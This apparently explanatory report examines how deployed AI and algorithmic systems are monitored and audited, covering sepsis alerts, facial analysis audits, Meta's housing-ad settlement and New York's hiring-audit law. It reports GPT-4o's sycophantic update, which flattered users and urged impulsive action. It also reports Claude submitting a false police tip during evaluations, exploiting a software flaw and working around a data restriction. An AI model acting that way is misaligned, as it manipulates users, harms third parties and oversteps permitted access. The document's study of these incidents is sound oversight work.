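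The new version still raises many false alarms. With its threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, although that is roughly double the old version's 7% to 14%. Only 2% to 4% of individual scores above the threshold came in the four hours before sepsis began. The share of patients is more useful to a hospital deciding whom to put on a watch list, while the share of scores matters more to a nurse deciding whether to respond immediately.

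The right threshold also depends on the hospital. The score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. The 60% at Michigan excludes the 30% of sepsis patients who met the criteria within an hour of arrival, before the hospital had the blood test result the model needs. If we include them, the model caught about 42%.

Many hospitals have been slow to switch. In August 2025, nearly three years after the new version came out, 95 health care organisations were using the new version and more than 100 still used the original. Wong and colleagues report that all four health systems in their study used the original for live alerts before they switched. Michigan switched in November 2024, more than three years after its own researchers published their criticism.

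The replacement is third-level evidence, because hospitals now get different alerts. The outside tests probably helped prompt it, since the new version addressed faults they had found, but Epic might have updated its model anyway.

### Measuring whether a hospital's monitoring helps patients

Wong and colleagues did not study whether the new version reduced deaths. A hospital could try to find out whether monitoring its AI tools saves lives by comparing death rates before and after monitoring began, but it would need a very large number of patients. About 10% of the sepsis patients in the four health systems died in hospital. Detecting a fall to 9% would require about 13,500 sepsis patients from before monitoring began and another 13,500 from after. The four systems together recorded 7,401 sepsis cases, over periods ranging from two months to a year and a half.

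A group of hospitals could start monitoring in random order, as the Norwegian surgical departments did with their checklist, and compare the hospitals that had started with those still waiting. This would be fairer than a before-and-after comparison. They could also measure something that responds faster than deaths, such as the time between the first signs of sepsis and the first dose of antibiotics. Faster treatment would be weaker evidence than fewer deaths, but a study could detect it with far fewer patients. The hospitals should also record whether each review led them to change, retrain or withdraw a tool.

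### OpenAI withdraws a flattering update

On Friday, 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days' exposure could affect many people.

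OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update's automated evaluations generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because those users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

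A larger trial would probably not have helped. Many people like a model that agrees with them, so more flattery might have improved the trial's results. The update's training may have had the same flaw, because it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of need had a similar fault.

The withdrawal is strong third-level evidence, and it comes closer than most cases to the fourth level. Without it, people would have gone on using the sycophantic version, at least for a while. But OpenAI didn't estimate how many people the update had harmed, and it is hard to know how much its monitoring added to what it would have learned from users' complaints anyway.

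OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let problems such as deception block a launch even when other results look good. In 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model was less honest with users, which is consistent with that promise.

### A false tip to the police

A single harmful act is much harder to find than the fault in GPT-4o, which was easy to notice because it showed up in so many conversations. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the site's form, indicating that it might have information about a case.

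The police learned of the tip from Anthropic on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The model had submitted it 81 days earlier, and that delay includes the time Anthropic took both to notice the tip and to report it. The police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

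Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published a report on this and similar behaviour, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In other cases Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. That seems right for the false tip, but the small impact was partly luck, because the site's own screening stopped the tip long before Anthropic reported it. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, and it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. The suspension is a third-level change, and it will prevent this kind of accident in those evaluations whether or not the new training works.

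Checking a random sample of a model's work is nearly useless for catching rare harmful acts. If a model did something harmful once in every 100,000 tasks, a team checking 100 tasks a week would take about 19 years on average to find a case. Software could scan every task instead, but if it wrongly flagged even 0.1% of harmless tasks, the team would have to read about 100 false alarms for each real case.

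Restricting the action itself is a better approach when the action is serious. For example, a company could hold any form addressed to the police or another government agency until a person approves it. This would delay some harmless forms, but the company wouldn't have to estimate an error rate or wait for a pattern to appear.

### 480 public incidents

These cases don't show how often organisations find their own faults. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) tried to measure this in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, using 480 incidents between 2020 and 2026 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. Internal monitoring had detected only 24 (5%). Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or legal proceedings exposed the other 456.

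The researchers also used software to search each incident's records for signs that the organisation had complied with the EU's rules on monitoring after release. They classed 87.5% of the internally detected incidents as fully or partly compliant, compared with 5.3% of the rest. They conclude that internal monitoring is at least a strong indicator of compliance and plausibly contributes to it.

This comparison is largely circular. The researchers coded compliance with the monitoring rule from how each incident was detected and whether the reports contained words associated with monitoring. An incident detected through internal monitoring was therefore likely to score well on compliance.

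Suppose that an incident counted as compliant if internal monitoring detected it or if the reports used a monitoring word, and that 5% of reports happened to use one. The compliance rates would be 100% for internally detected incidents and 5% for the others, even if monitoring changed nothing else the organisations did. The actual coding must have been more complicated, since 3 of the 24 internally detected incidents didn't qualify, but most of the gap could have arisen this way.

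Mumtaz and colleagues warn that 24 incidents is a small sample and that organisations with internal monitoring may be better run in general, but a larger sample of better-matched organisations would still have the circularity problem. They also coded the incidents against NIST's voluntary guidelines, which covered monitoring as well as other responses, such as public disclosure and shutting a system down. The gap was much smaller, with 95.8% of internally detected incidents and 58.1% of the others showing at least moderate alignment.

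The word "compliant" is also too strong, because some of the incidents happened years before the EU adopted its rules in 2024, and a news report may not mention monitoring that did take place. The study is best read as weak first-level evidence about whether organisations monitored their systems at all.

The 5% figure has a different problem, which the researchers acknowledge. A public database omits faults that companies find and fix quietly. Suppose companies detect 300 faults and fix 280 of them before anyone outside notices, while outsiders find another 380. The database would then contain 400 incidents, of which companies detected 20, or 5%. The true share would be 300 out of 680, or 44%. The figure is therefore good evidence that outsiders expose most of the failures the public hears about, but a poor measure of how well companies monitor their systems.

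Reports about medical devices have similar gaps. *Methodologies for generating and evaluating clinical and performance evidence* lists underreporting, late warnings and missing denominators, since nobody knows how many times people used a device without trouble. Researchers can use such reports to notice a trend, but not to calculate a failure rate.

In 57.5% of the 480 incidents, the reports contained signs that someone had recalled, suspended or removed the system, usually after harm and under outside pressure. This is some evidence of the third level, but a news story about a suspension doesn't establish that it happened or lasted. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) gives the same warning about the responses it collected from 9,705 entries in three incident databases. Some of those responses were only promises or advice to users. Others were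 denials, which the researchers think can prolong harm by keeping information from regulators and the public.

A company could measure its own monitoring more directly by planting faults. It might add 50 claims with known errors to a benefits tool's workload, or have a test agent attempt 50 forbidden actions in a closed environment, then count how many its staff noticed and how long they took. The results would apply only to the kinds of faults the company thought to plant, but they would include both the faults staff caught quietly and those they missed.

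## Audits by outsiders and what companies changed

Journalists, researchers and other outsiders exposed 95% of the incidents that Mumtaz and colleagues counted. An outside audit is a planned attempt to expose faults in a company's system. Auditors don't need the company's consent if they can use the system as an ordinary customer would. They test it, publish the results, naming the company, and hope that customers, reporters, rivals or regulators will put pressure on the company. Some months later they repeat the test to check whether the company has made any repairs it announced.

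### Gender Shades and its follow-up

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guess whether a photographed face is a man's or a woman's. IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++, sold these programs to software developers. Buolamwini and Gebru built their own test from official photos of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries, because existing collections contained mostly light-skinned people. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the new test, compared with 4.4% of a collection from NIST.

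That difference can hide a serious fault. Microsoft's program got 6.3% of the new photos wrong. If it had the same error rate for each group on NIST's mix of people, its overall error rate would be

0.044 × 20.8% + 0.160 × 6.0% + 0.202 × 1.7% + 0.594 × 0% ≈ 2.2%.

The four terms are for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. A company could truthfully report almost 98% accuracy on such a test even if its program misclassified one in five darker-skinned women.

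The companies received the paper in December 2017, and the results became public in February 2018. The auditors took this delay from computer security, where people who find a flaw often give the manufacturer time to fix it before they publish it. IBM took 66 days to release a new version, Microsoft 189 and Megvii 190.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

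| | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 6.6% |

IBM had reported a much lower error rate for darker-skinned women, 3.5%, from its own version of the test, but it had counted only the answers its program gave with at least 99% confidence. This is a good reason for outsiders to do the retest.

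### Were the unnamed companies a fair comparison?

In 2018 Amazon's program did about as badly on darker-skinned women as IBM's and Megvii's had done before the audit. Raji and Buolamwini lean towards the view that the named companies would have stayed at that level without the bad publicity, although they acknowledge its main weakness, that nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. Amazon's program may have improved as much as IBM's without the company being named, if its error rate was 49% that year, or not at all, if it was 31%.

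Two companies make a small comparison group, and the researchers did not choose them at random. They picked Amazon because police were using its software, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades. Kairos therefore knew about the audit and may have felt some of the same pressure as the audited companies, which would make the audit's effect look smaller than it was. IBM's result was also fairly close to Kairos's. Of roughly 270 darker-skinned women in the test, IBM's program got about 46 wrong and Kairos's about 61.

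The companies' own behaviour is better evidence. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they released their updates, and all three companies named in the audit made their largest improvements for darker-skinned women, the group it had highlighted. They might have updated their programs anyway, but probably not so soon or with so much attention to this group. This is about as convincing as third-level evidence can be without random assignment.

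It is less clear how far the improvement extended beyond the test. The photos came from public websites and the paper explained how to rebuild the collection, so a company could have tuned its program to those faces. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) mentions three later audits that adapted the method to Indian faces and voices and found that commercial programs did much worse than on Western tests. Guessing gender is also a different task from recognising a person. In 2019 NIST tested 189 algorithms that judge whether two photos show the same person, and some falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones.

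Nobody measured whether the updates improved daily life for darker-skinned women. The repairs may even have harmed some people, because IBM responded to the audit by building a more diverse face recognition dataset from Flickr photos of people who had not agreed to be included. In June 2020 IBM left the face recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to the police for a time. Those decisions followed nationwide protests over racial equality, so the audit was at most one cause among several.

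### From paired ads to a court settlement

Meta's problem with housing ads was harder to fix, because it came from the way the company sells advertising. An advertiser on Facebook chooses who may see an ad, but Meta's software decides who actually does. For each chance to show an ad, the software ranks the competing ads by

bid × estimated chance that the person responds + ad quality.

If the software predicts that white users are more likely to click on an ad for a flat in a certain district, it will tend to show them the ad more often, even if the landlord wanted to reach everyone.

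Outside researchers detected this by buying pairs of ads. If two ads have the same audience and budget but reach different people, the landlord's choice of audience can't be the reason. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ali, Sapiezynski and their co-authors used such pairs to show that delivery was skewed by gender and race. In 2019 Meta settled with the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, and agreed to change its advertising tools. Sapiezynski and others later tested Special Ad Audience, one of the tools meant to comply with the settlement, and found that demographic bias remained.

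The American government sued Meta in June 2022 and settled within a week. According to the Justice Department's summary of *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta had to pay $115,054, then the maximum penalty under the housing law, stop offering Special Ad Audience for housing ads, and build a new system to even out who sees those ads. The last two requirements mattered far more than the penalty, which was trivial for a company of Meta's size.

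The research probably contributed to the lawsuit, but nobody can say how much. The federal housing department had done its own investigation, and Imana and colleagues credit journalists, civil rights auditors and academics with showing that the delivery software needed to change.

### How the Variance Reduction System works

Meta's new system, the Variance Reduction System, compares the people who see an ad with the people who could have seen it. For each group, it takes the share of the ad's views that went to that group and the share of all recent ad views, among everyone eligible, that went to the same group. The variance is half the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs:

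variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|.

Variance here means the share of an ad's views that Meta would have to move between groups to match the mix of eligible views, which differs from its meaning in statistics. Suppose Black users account for 20% of eligible views, Hispanic users 15%, white users 60% and others 5%. If the ad's views are split 10%, 10%, 75% and 5%, in the same order, the variance is ½ × (10 + 5 + 15 + 0) = 15%. Meta's system tries to shift views toward the eligible mix by raising or lowering the advertiser's bid as the ad runs.

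The settlement sets a target for the share of housing ads that must stay within a limit, such as a variance of 10%. For larger ads, with at least about 1,000 views, the figures at the 10% limit were:

| | Target, first period | Result, first period | Final target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% |

The first two columns come from Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviews Meta's compliance. In July 2023, Meta announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that Guidehouse had verified that the system met the agreed standards. The first results would have fallen short of the final targets, so Meta still had to improve.

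Guidehouse's review is a limited check because it recalculated the variance from data that Meta had already added up. Its figures matched Meta's exactly, including in later reports. That is good evidence that Meta's arithmetic was right, but the review would not catch errors in the underlying data. According to Imana and colleagues, Meta proposed the reviewer and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent. The reviewer has no privileged access to Meta's internal data and doesn't run test ads.

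### What the independent test found

Imana and colleagues bought 36 pairs of test ads, for products such as golf, insurance and university courses, and labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad to switch the system on. Each ad ran for a day on a budget of $20. They built the audiences from North Carolina's voter records, which include race.

With the system on, the variance by race fell from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 pairs that measured it, and to below 5% in 15 of them. The variance by gender had less room to fall, since it was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs. The researchers couldn't see the true eligible mix, so they estimated it by averaging the delivery of the ads with the system on. This favours the system somewhat, because it compares those ads with their own average. But the system clearly had an effect, since the ads with it on reached much more similar audiences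 than the ads without it.

With the system on, ads also reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. For example, if a landlord's ad would have reached 650 white and 350 Black users without the system, and reaches 540 and 360 with it, the Black share rises from 35% to 40%, but only 10 more Black users see the ad, and 110 fewer white users do. Some real results were worse than this example. In four of six comparisons using an ad for a hair product, both groups saw the ad less.

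The settlement permits this because its targets count views rather than people. Imana and colleagues point out that an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. The targets also treat an ad with a thousand views the same as one with a million. Using data on political ads, the researchers calculated that Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving the largest 19% of ads, which account for 79% of all views, unbalanced. They don't show that Meta did this, but outsiders couldn't tell from the published compliance figures.

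The researchers tried a method based on splitting an ad's budget. It reached more people in every group than Meta's system did and cost advertisers less.

The settlement changed a deployed system, and an outside test confirmed the change. It is unknown whether the change helped anyone find a home. To find out, an evaluation would have to follow people looking for housing, including those who no longer saw an ad because the landlord's budget ran out sooner.

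### What court supervision added

Meta later extended the system voluntarily to job and credit ads, which allows a rare comparison with housing ads, where it was legally required. Imana and colleagues ran the hair product ad under each label. Its audience was about 60–65% Black with the system off, 43–44% when the ad was labelled as housing, and 55–60% when it was labelled as a job or credit ad. Under the job and credit labels, its variance stayed above the 10% limit for housing ads.

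The company and the ad were the same in each case, so the legal duty could plausibly explain the gap. However, the test used only one ad and three audiences, and Meta had not promised that job and credit ads would meet the housing limits. The result is still a useful warning about voluntary commitments, because an advertiser who read that Meta had extended the system to those ads would probably expect it to work as well for them as for housing.

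The settlement included safeguards for the housing rules that the voluntary extension lacked. Meta and the government agreed on numerical targets, and Meta had to report on them every four months. The public could read the reviewer's reports, and under the terms the Justice Department announced, the court had the final say in disputes over information. These terms kept Meta from quietly relaxing the targets, but they didn't ensure that the targets were well designed.

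The court's oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. It is unclear whether Meta still runs the system for housing ads on the same terms.

### Audits that nobody could read

Gender Shades and the Meta case are famous partly because changes followed. Suppose 10 of 100 outside audits lead to a change. If reporters cover nine of those 10 and nine of the other 90, half of the audits they cover will have led to a change, compared with 10% of all audits.

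Galdon Clavell and Magaard count fewer than 20 published audits and assessments of working AI systems over ten years in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, although researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. They write for Eticas, which carried out many of the audits they discuss, and they want funders to pay for more audits, so they have an interest in the conclusion. But they also report several of their own audits that led to no known change.

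The most troubling of these concerned a national system in Latin America that scored 3.9 million children for risk. The developers trained it to predict whether a child would enter a protection programme that separated them from their family. They chose this outcome because it was the easiest to predict, although many children suffer serious abuse or neglect without entering such a programme. The system also scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, though its training data included nobody of that age.

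The system's headline figure was an AUC of 0.94. About 3 in every 1,000 children were separated from their families, and the system flagged roughly the top 5% of scores. Among 100,000 children, it would flag about 5,000. At the 73% detection rate the auditors measured, it would flag 219 of the 300 children who were later separated and miss 81. A caseworker who knew only the AUC might trust a low score too much.

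Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. The auditors don't know whether anyone adopted their recommendations, and they assume the system is still running. A second Eticas audit, of a national system for matching job seekers with vacancies, also remains unpublished.

Publishing an audit doesn't guarantee that the developer will fix the system either. In 2021 Eticas published an audit of Robot Laura, a system that warns Brazilian hospitals when patients may be getting worse. When it flagged patients aged 18 to 39, it was right for 68% of the men but only 39% of the women. It also underestimated the risk for many women in that age group. The hospitals and the public could at least read the findings, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't report that the developer changed the model. They regard publication as the step that turns an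 audit into accountability, which seems right as far as it goes, but patients may be no better off after an accurate report is published.

### Access and its price

Outside auditors can test only a system's visible behavior. Buolamwini and Gebru could measure which faces a program got wrong, but they couldn't inspect its training data to find out why. Auditors who go beyond ordinary use may also break a company's terms of service or American computer crime law.

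Auditors with inside access learn more, but often have to sign a confidentiality agreement first. Eticas had the child-welfare system's data, but six years later it still could not name the country. Imana and colleagues published everything, though they had little more than an advertising account to work with. When Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana, it was refused access and could publish only its method and its human rights findings.

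A court can sometimes give outsiders access to a system without secrecy. In Buenos Aires, civil society groups challenged a facial recognition system that was legally restricted to finding fugitives. Court-ordered examinations showed that officials had used it to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and the court declared the system unconstitutional.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the AI "black box" is largely a myth, because auditors can learn most of what they need from what happens to people. They usefully correct the idea that every audit needs access to a model's inner workings, but they are too optimistic about cases such as Meta's, where outsiders had to guess the makeup of the eligible audience, which determined whether an ad complied.

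### Who should audit the auditors?

People tend to trust outside audits more than internal ones. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, attribute this partly to companies rarely sharing their internal audit results. But an outside auditor whom the company chooses and pays has some of the same reasons to be lenient as the company's staff, since the company may well pass over a firm known for finding problems. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) warns that auditors under New York's hiring law have an incentive to be only as independent as the rules require, and that weak audits can distract from harm or excuse it.

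*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a permanent body to write and update the rules for AI audits, like those in accounting and aviation. They think fixed standards go out of date too quickly. ChatGPT, for example, got a new underlying model and the ability to handle images within a year, so a test written for the first version would have missed much of what the later one could do. The board would also want auditors to examine how a company develops its models and whether its staff take safety seriously, because some faults can't be seen in the finished product.

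*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests giving an oversight body more power over auditors, including the power to accredit them, withdraw accreditation and fine them for serious violations. The body might also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. This idea is especially good, because an auditor who knows that someone may redo the work has a reason to be careful even when the client would prefer otherwise.

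One serious objection to such a board, which Manheim and colleagues acknowledge, is that an industry can capture the body meant to regulate it. The people who know most about advanced AI often work for the companies that build it, and company representatives in the European Commission's expert group had already weakened the Commission's ethics guidelines. A board would also face the disputes over what counts as fair. If it let each auditor choose a definition, a company could hire the auditor whose definition suits it.

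Accreditation could also shut out useful critics. Buolamwini and Gebru did not need a licence to test IBM's software, and IBM could have dismissed their results more easily if companies had to answer only accredited auditors. A board could avoid this by regulating only the audits that companies commission.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard want funders to require publication in the contract before an audit begins, when nobody knows whether the findings will be embarrassing. The requirement is meant to get reports to people like the caseworkers who used the child-welfare system, who would not have received the report on it even under better standards.

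## Audits required by law, and whether they are enforced

A law can require both an audit and its publication, so that neither depends on a funder or a willing company. New York City tried this for hiring software with Local Law 144, which it passed in 2021 and began enforcing in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that no other government had yet required bias audits of commercial algorithms.

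### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers software that scores, ranks or classifies candidates for a job or a promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if:

- an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year
- the employer has published a summary of the results
- the employer has told candidates who live in the city, at least 10 business days in advance, that it will use the tool and what the tool will assess

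The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains the details in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The law covers tools that only screen applications, even if a person makes the final choice, but not tools that search for people to invite to apply. The employer, not the vendor, is responsible for the audit. Auditors don't need the city's approval, but they can't have helped build the tool, and they can't work for or have a material financial interest in the employer or the vendor. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

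The definition of a covered tool gives employers a lot of control over whether they need an audit. The software must "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, which under the city's rules means that the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers score applicants with the same software. One gives the score 60% of the weight and an interview 40%, and the other does the reverse. Only the first needs an audit, and applicants have no way of knowing which one that is.

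### The impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most-selected group.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance. The selection rates are 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. They may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

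American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a rough sign that a hiring procedure may discriminate. This "four-fifths rule" is not the legal test for discrimination, and Local Law 144 doesn't adopt it or any other minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might be breaking anti-discrimination law, which other agencies enforce.

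The ratio also does not measure whether the tool chooses good candidates. Software that picked applicants at random would score close to 1 in a large sample.

In a small sample, chance alone can produce a worrying ratio. If a fair tool advances 45% of applicants, then with 100 applicants of each sex, a gap as large as 50 men to 40 women will appear about one time in six. With 1,000 of each, chance would almost never produce a gap of 10 percentage points. The law requires auditors to publish the number of applicants, which helps, but the department has set no standard for statistical significance.

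### Applicants whose sex or race is unknown

Many applicants don't state their sex or race, and auditors leave these applicants out of the calculation. Suppose another 20 women applied to the employer in the example without stating their sex, and the tool rejected them all. The tool would then have advanced 40 of 120 women, or 33%, and the true ratio would be 0.33 / 0.5 ≈ 0.67, but the published ratio would still be 0.8.

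Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far missing answers could move a group's selection rate. If *s* members of the group advanced out of *n* who applied, and *x* applicants didn't state their group, the true rate lies between

*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

The lower figure assumes that all the unknown applicants belonged to the group and failed, and the upper figure assumes that they all belonged to it and advanced. For the women in the example, the figures are 40 / 120 and 60 / 120, so the impact ratio could be anything from 0.67 to 1.

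An auditor can narrow this range by checking what happened to the unknown applicants. If the tool rejected all 20, the ratio could range from 0.67 if they were all women to 0.96 if they were all men. It could still fall on either side of 0.8, but a reader would know that a perfect score was impossible. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that the law require this extra calculation. The city already makes auditors report how many applicants they left out. It also forbids them to guess anyone's sex or race, for instance from a first name, which prevents one kind of error but doesn't supply the missing data.

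### A search of 391 employers

In autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University look for the audits and notices. The students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would, spending up to 30 minutes on each.

| | Employers | Audit found | Notice found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
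| Without jobs open there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Of the 267 employers with jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit, but the other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no published audit may not use hiring software, or may have decided that its software falls outside the definition. It may also have sent its notices by email, hidden the audit in an obscure part of its website, or ignored the law. The share of employers using covered tools that had published an audit could therefore be anywhere from 5%, if all 267 used them, to 100%, if only those 14 did.

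Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't identify those that don't. They also emailed the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. Some were probably right, but outsiders can't check which.

The sample came mostly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops, warehouses or restaurants. But the sampled employers offer professional jobs and often have legal departments, so one might expect them to comply more often than most.

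The law relies partly on applicants reading the audit results and avoiding employers with biased tools. But the students searching for audits often ran out of time after clicking through 17 to 19 pages, and they frequently mistook other documents, such as diversity statements, for audits. None of the audits explained its figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Even a clear audit would be of limited use to someone who needs a job, since the law doesn't generally require employers to offer a human review instead.

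### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over 18 months searching for every audit. By November 2024 they had 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool for one type of job. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500. By an industry estimate, more than 98% of those companies use software to track job applications. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap between 2% and 98% doesn't measure how many companies broke it.

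Many employers also seem to have stopped meeting the yearly requirement. The researchers found a 2024 follow-up to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers or auditors had posted the new report at the old web address, which erased the earlier results and made it harder to see whether a tool had improved.

More than half of the audits (53%) had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios involved race, alone or in combination with sex. Wright and colleagues had reported something that sounds very different, with only nine of 386 ratios (2.3%) below 0.8. But those 386 ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 per report. If each ratio had an independent 2.3% chance of being low, the chance that a report would contain at least one is

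1 − 0.977³⁰ ≈ 50%.

The two results are therefore compatible. An employer can truthfully say that nearly all its ratios are above 0.8, even though about half of all audits contain a warning sign. Neither figure shows whether a particular tool is biased, because low ratios are most likely to arise by chance in small groups.

Missing data make the published ratios harder to trust. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Where Gerchick and colleagues could calculate limits, 70% of the ratios might have been below 0.8. That figure is a worst case because it assumes that all the unknown applicants belonged to the group being examined. When the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the others, the figure fell to 28%. The second assumption is more realistic on average,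 but it could be badly wrong for some employers, for example if Black applicants are less willing to state their race.

### Whose data the auditors used

The law lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, which can be sensible when each employer has few applicants. However, disparities between groups may be quite different at an employer that advances the top 10% of scores than at one that advances the top half, and a pooled audit combines their results. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. They found several employers whose audits contained identical results.

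If there is too little real data, the auditor can use test data, for which the department has set no requirements. About 16% of the reports used test data. In one, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number generator. Such scores tend to look fair whatever the real software does. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, by Cen and Alur (2024), points out that the city's rules leave auditors to decide what access they need, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor can build the test data in several reasonable ways and get very different results.

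The rules are more exact about tools that score applicants, but they require a poor measure. Auditors must compare how often members of each group score above the median of all applicants.

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the median | 540 | 460 | 0.85 |
| Score in the top 10% | 118 | 82 | 0.69 |

An employer that interviews only the top 10% would publish a ratio of 0.85, although the actual ratio for women who apply there is 0.69. A small difference in average scores produces a larger gap among the highest scorers, and popular employers mostly choose from that group. Requiring each employer to report the ratio at its own cut-off would fix this at almost no cost.

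Some companies presented their audits as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor gave tools a "pass" even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

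The audits provide evidence of the second level, since many of them found low ratios. But the law does not require anyone to respond to a low ratio by fixing the tool or even explaining the result.

### Why an employer might hide a bad result

An employer that publishes a low ratio gives rejected applicants and federal regulators evidence they could use in a discrimination case, so it may be safer not to publish. Wright and colleagues describe a companion study in which several auditors told interviewers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The auditors also said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fall below 0.8 on some measure.

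The size of the incentive depends on how likely the city is to catch an employer. At $1,500 a day, a single violation lasting a year would cost

365 × $1,500 = $547,500.

Suppose an audit costs $20,000. An employer that expects a good result and cares only about money will comply if the chance of getting caught is above 20,000 / 547,500, or about 4%. If publishing a bad result adds an expected $100,000 in legal costs, an employer that expects a bad result will comply only if the chance is above 120,000 / 547,500, or about 22%. So if the city catches one violator in ten, only employers that expect good results will publish their audits.

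The costs here are invented, and the law doesn't make clear whether a violation means one tool, one job advertisement or one applicant, so the real fine could be far larger. But under a wide range of figures, weak enforcement would reduce the number of audits and make the published ones unrepresentative, with the most biased tools missing.

Applicants can't make up for weak enforcement by the city, because Local Law 144 gives them no right to sue under it.

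### State auditors check the city's work

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The Comptroller's staff first tested the complaints system, which the city mostly relied on to find violations. They made test calls to 311, the city's complaint line, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

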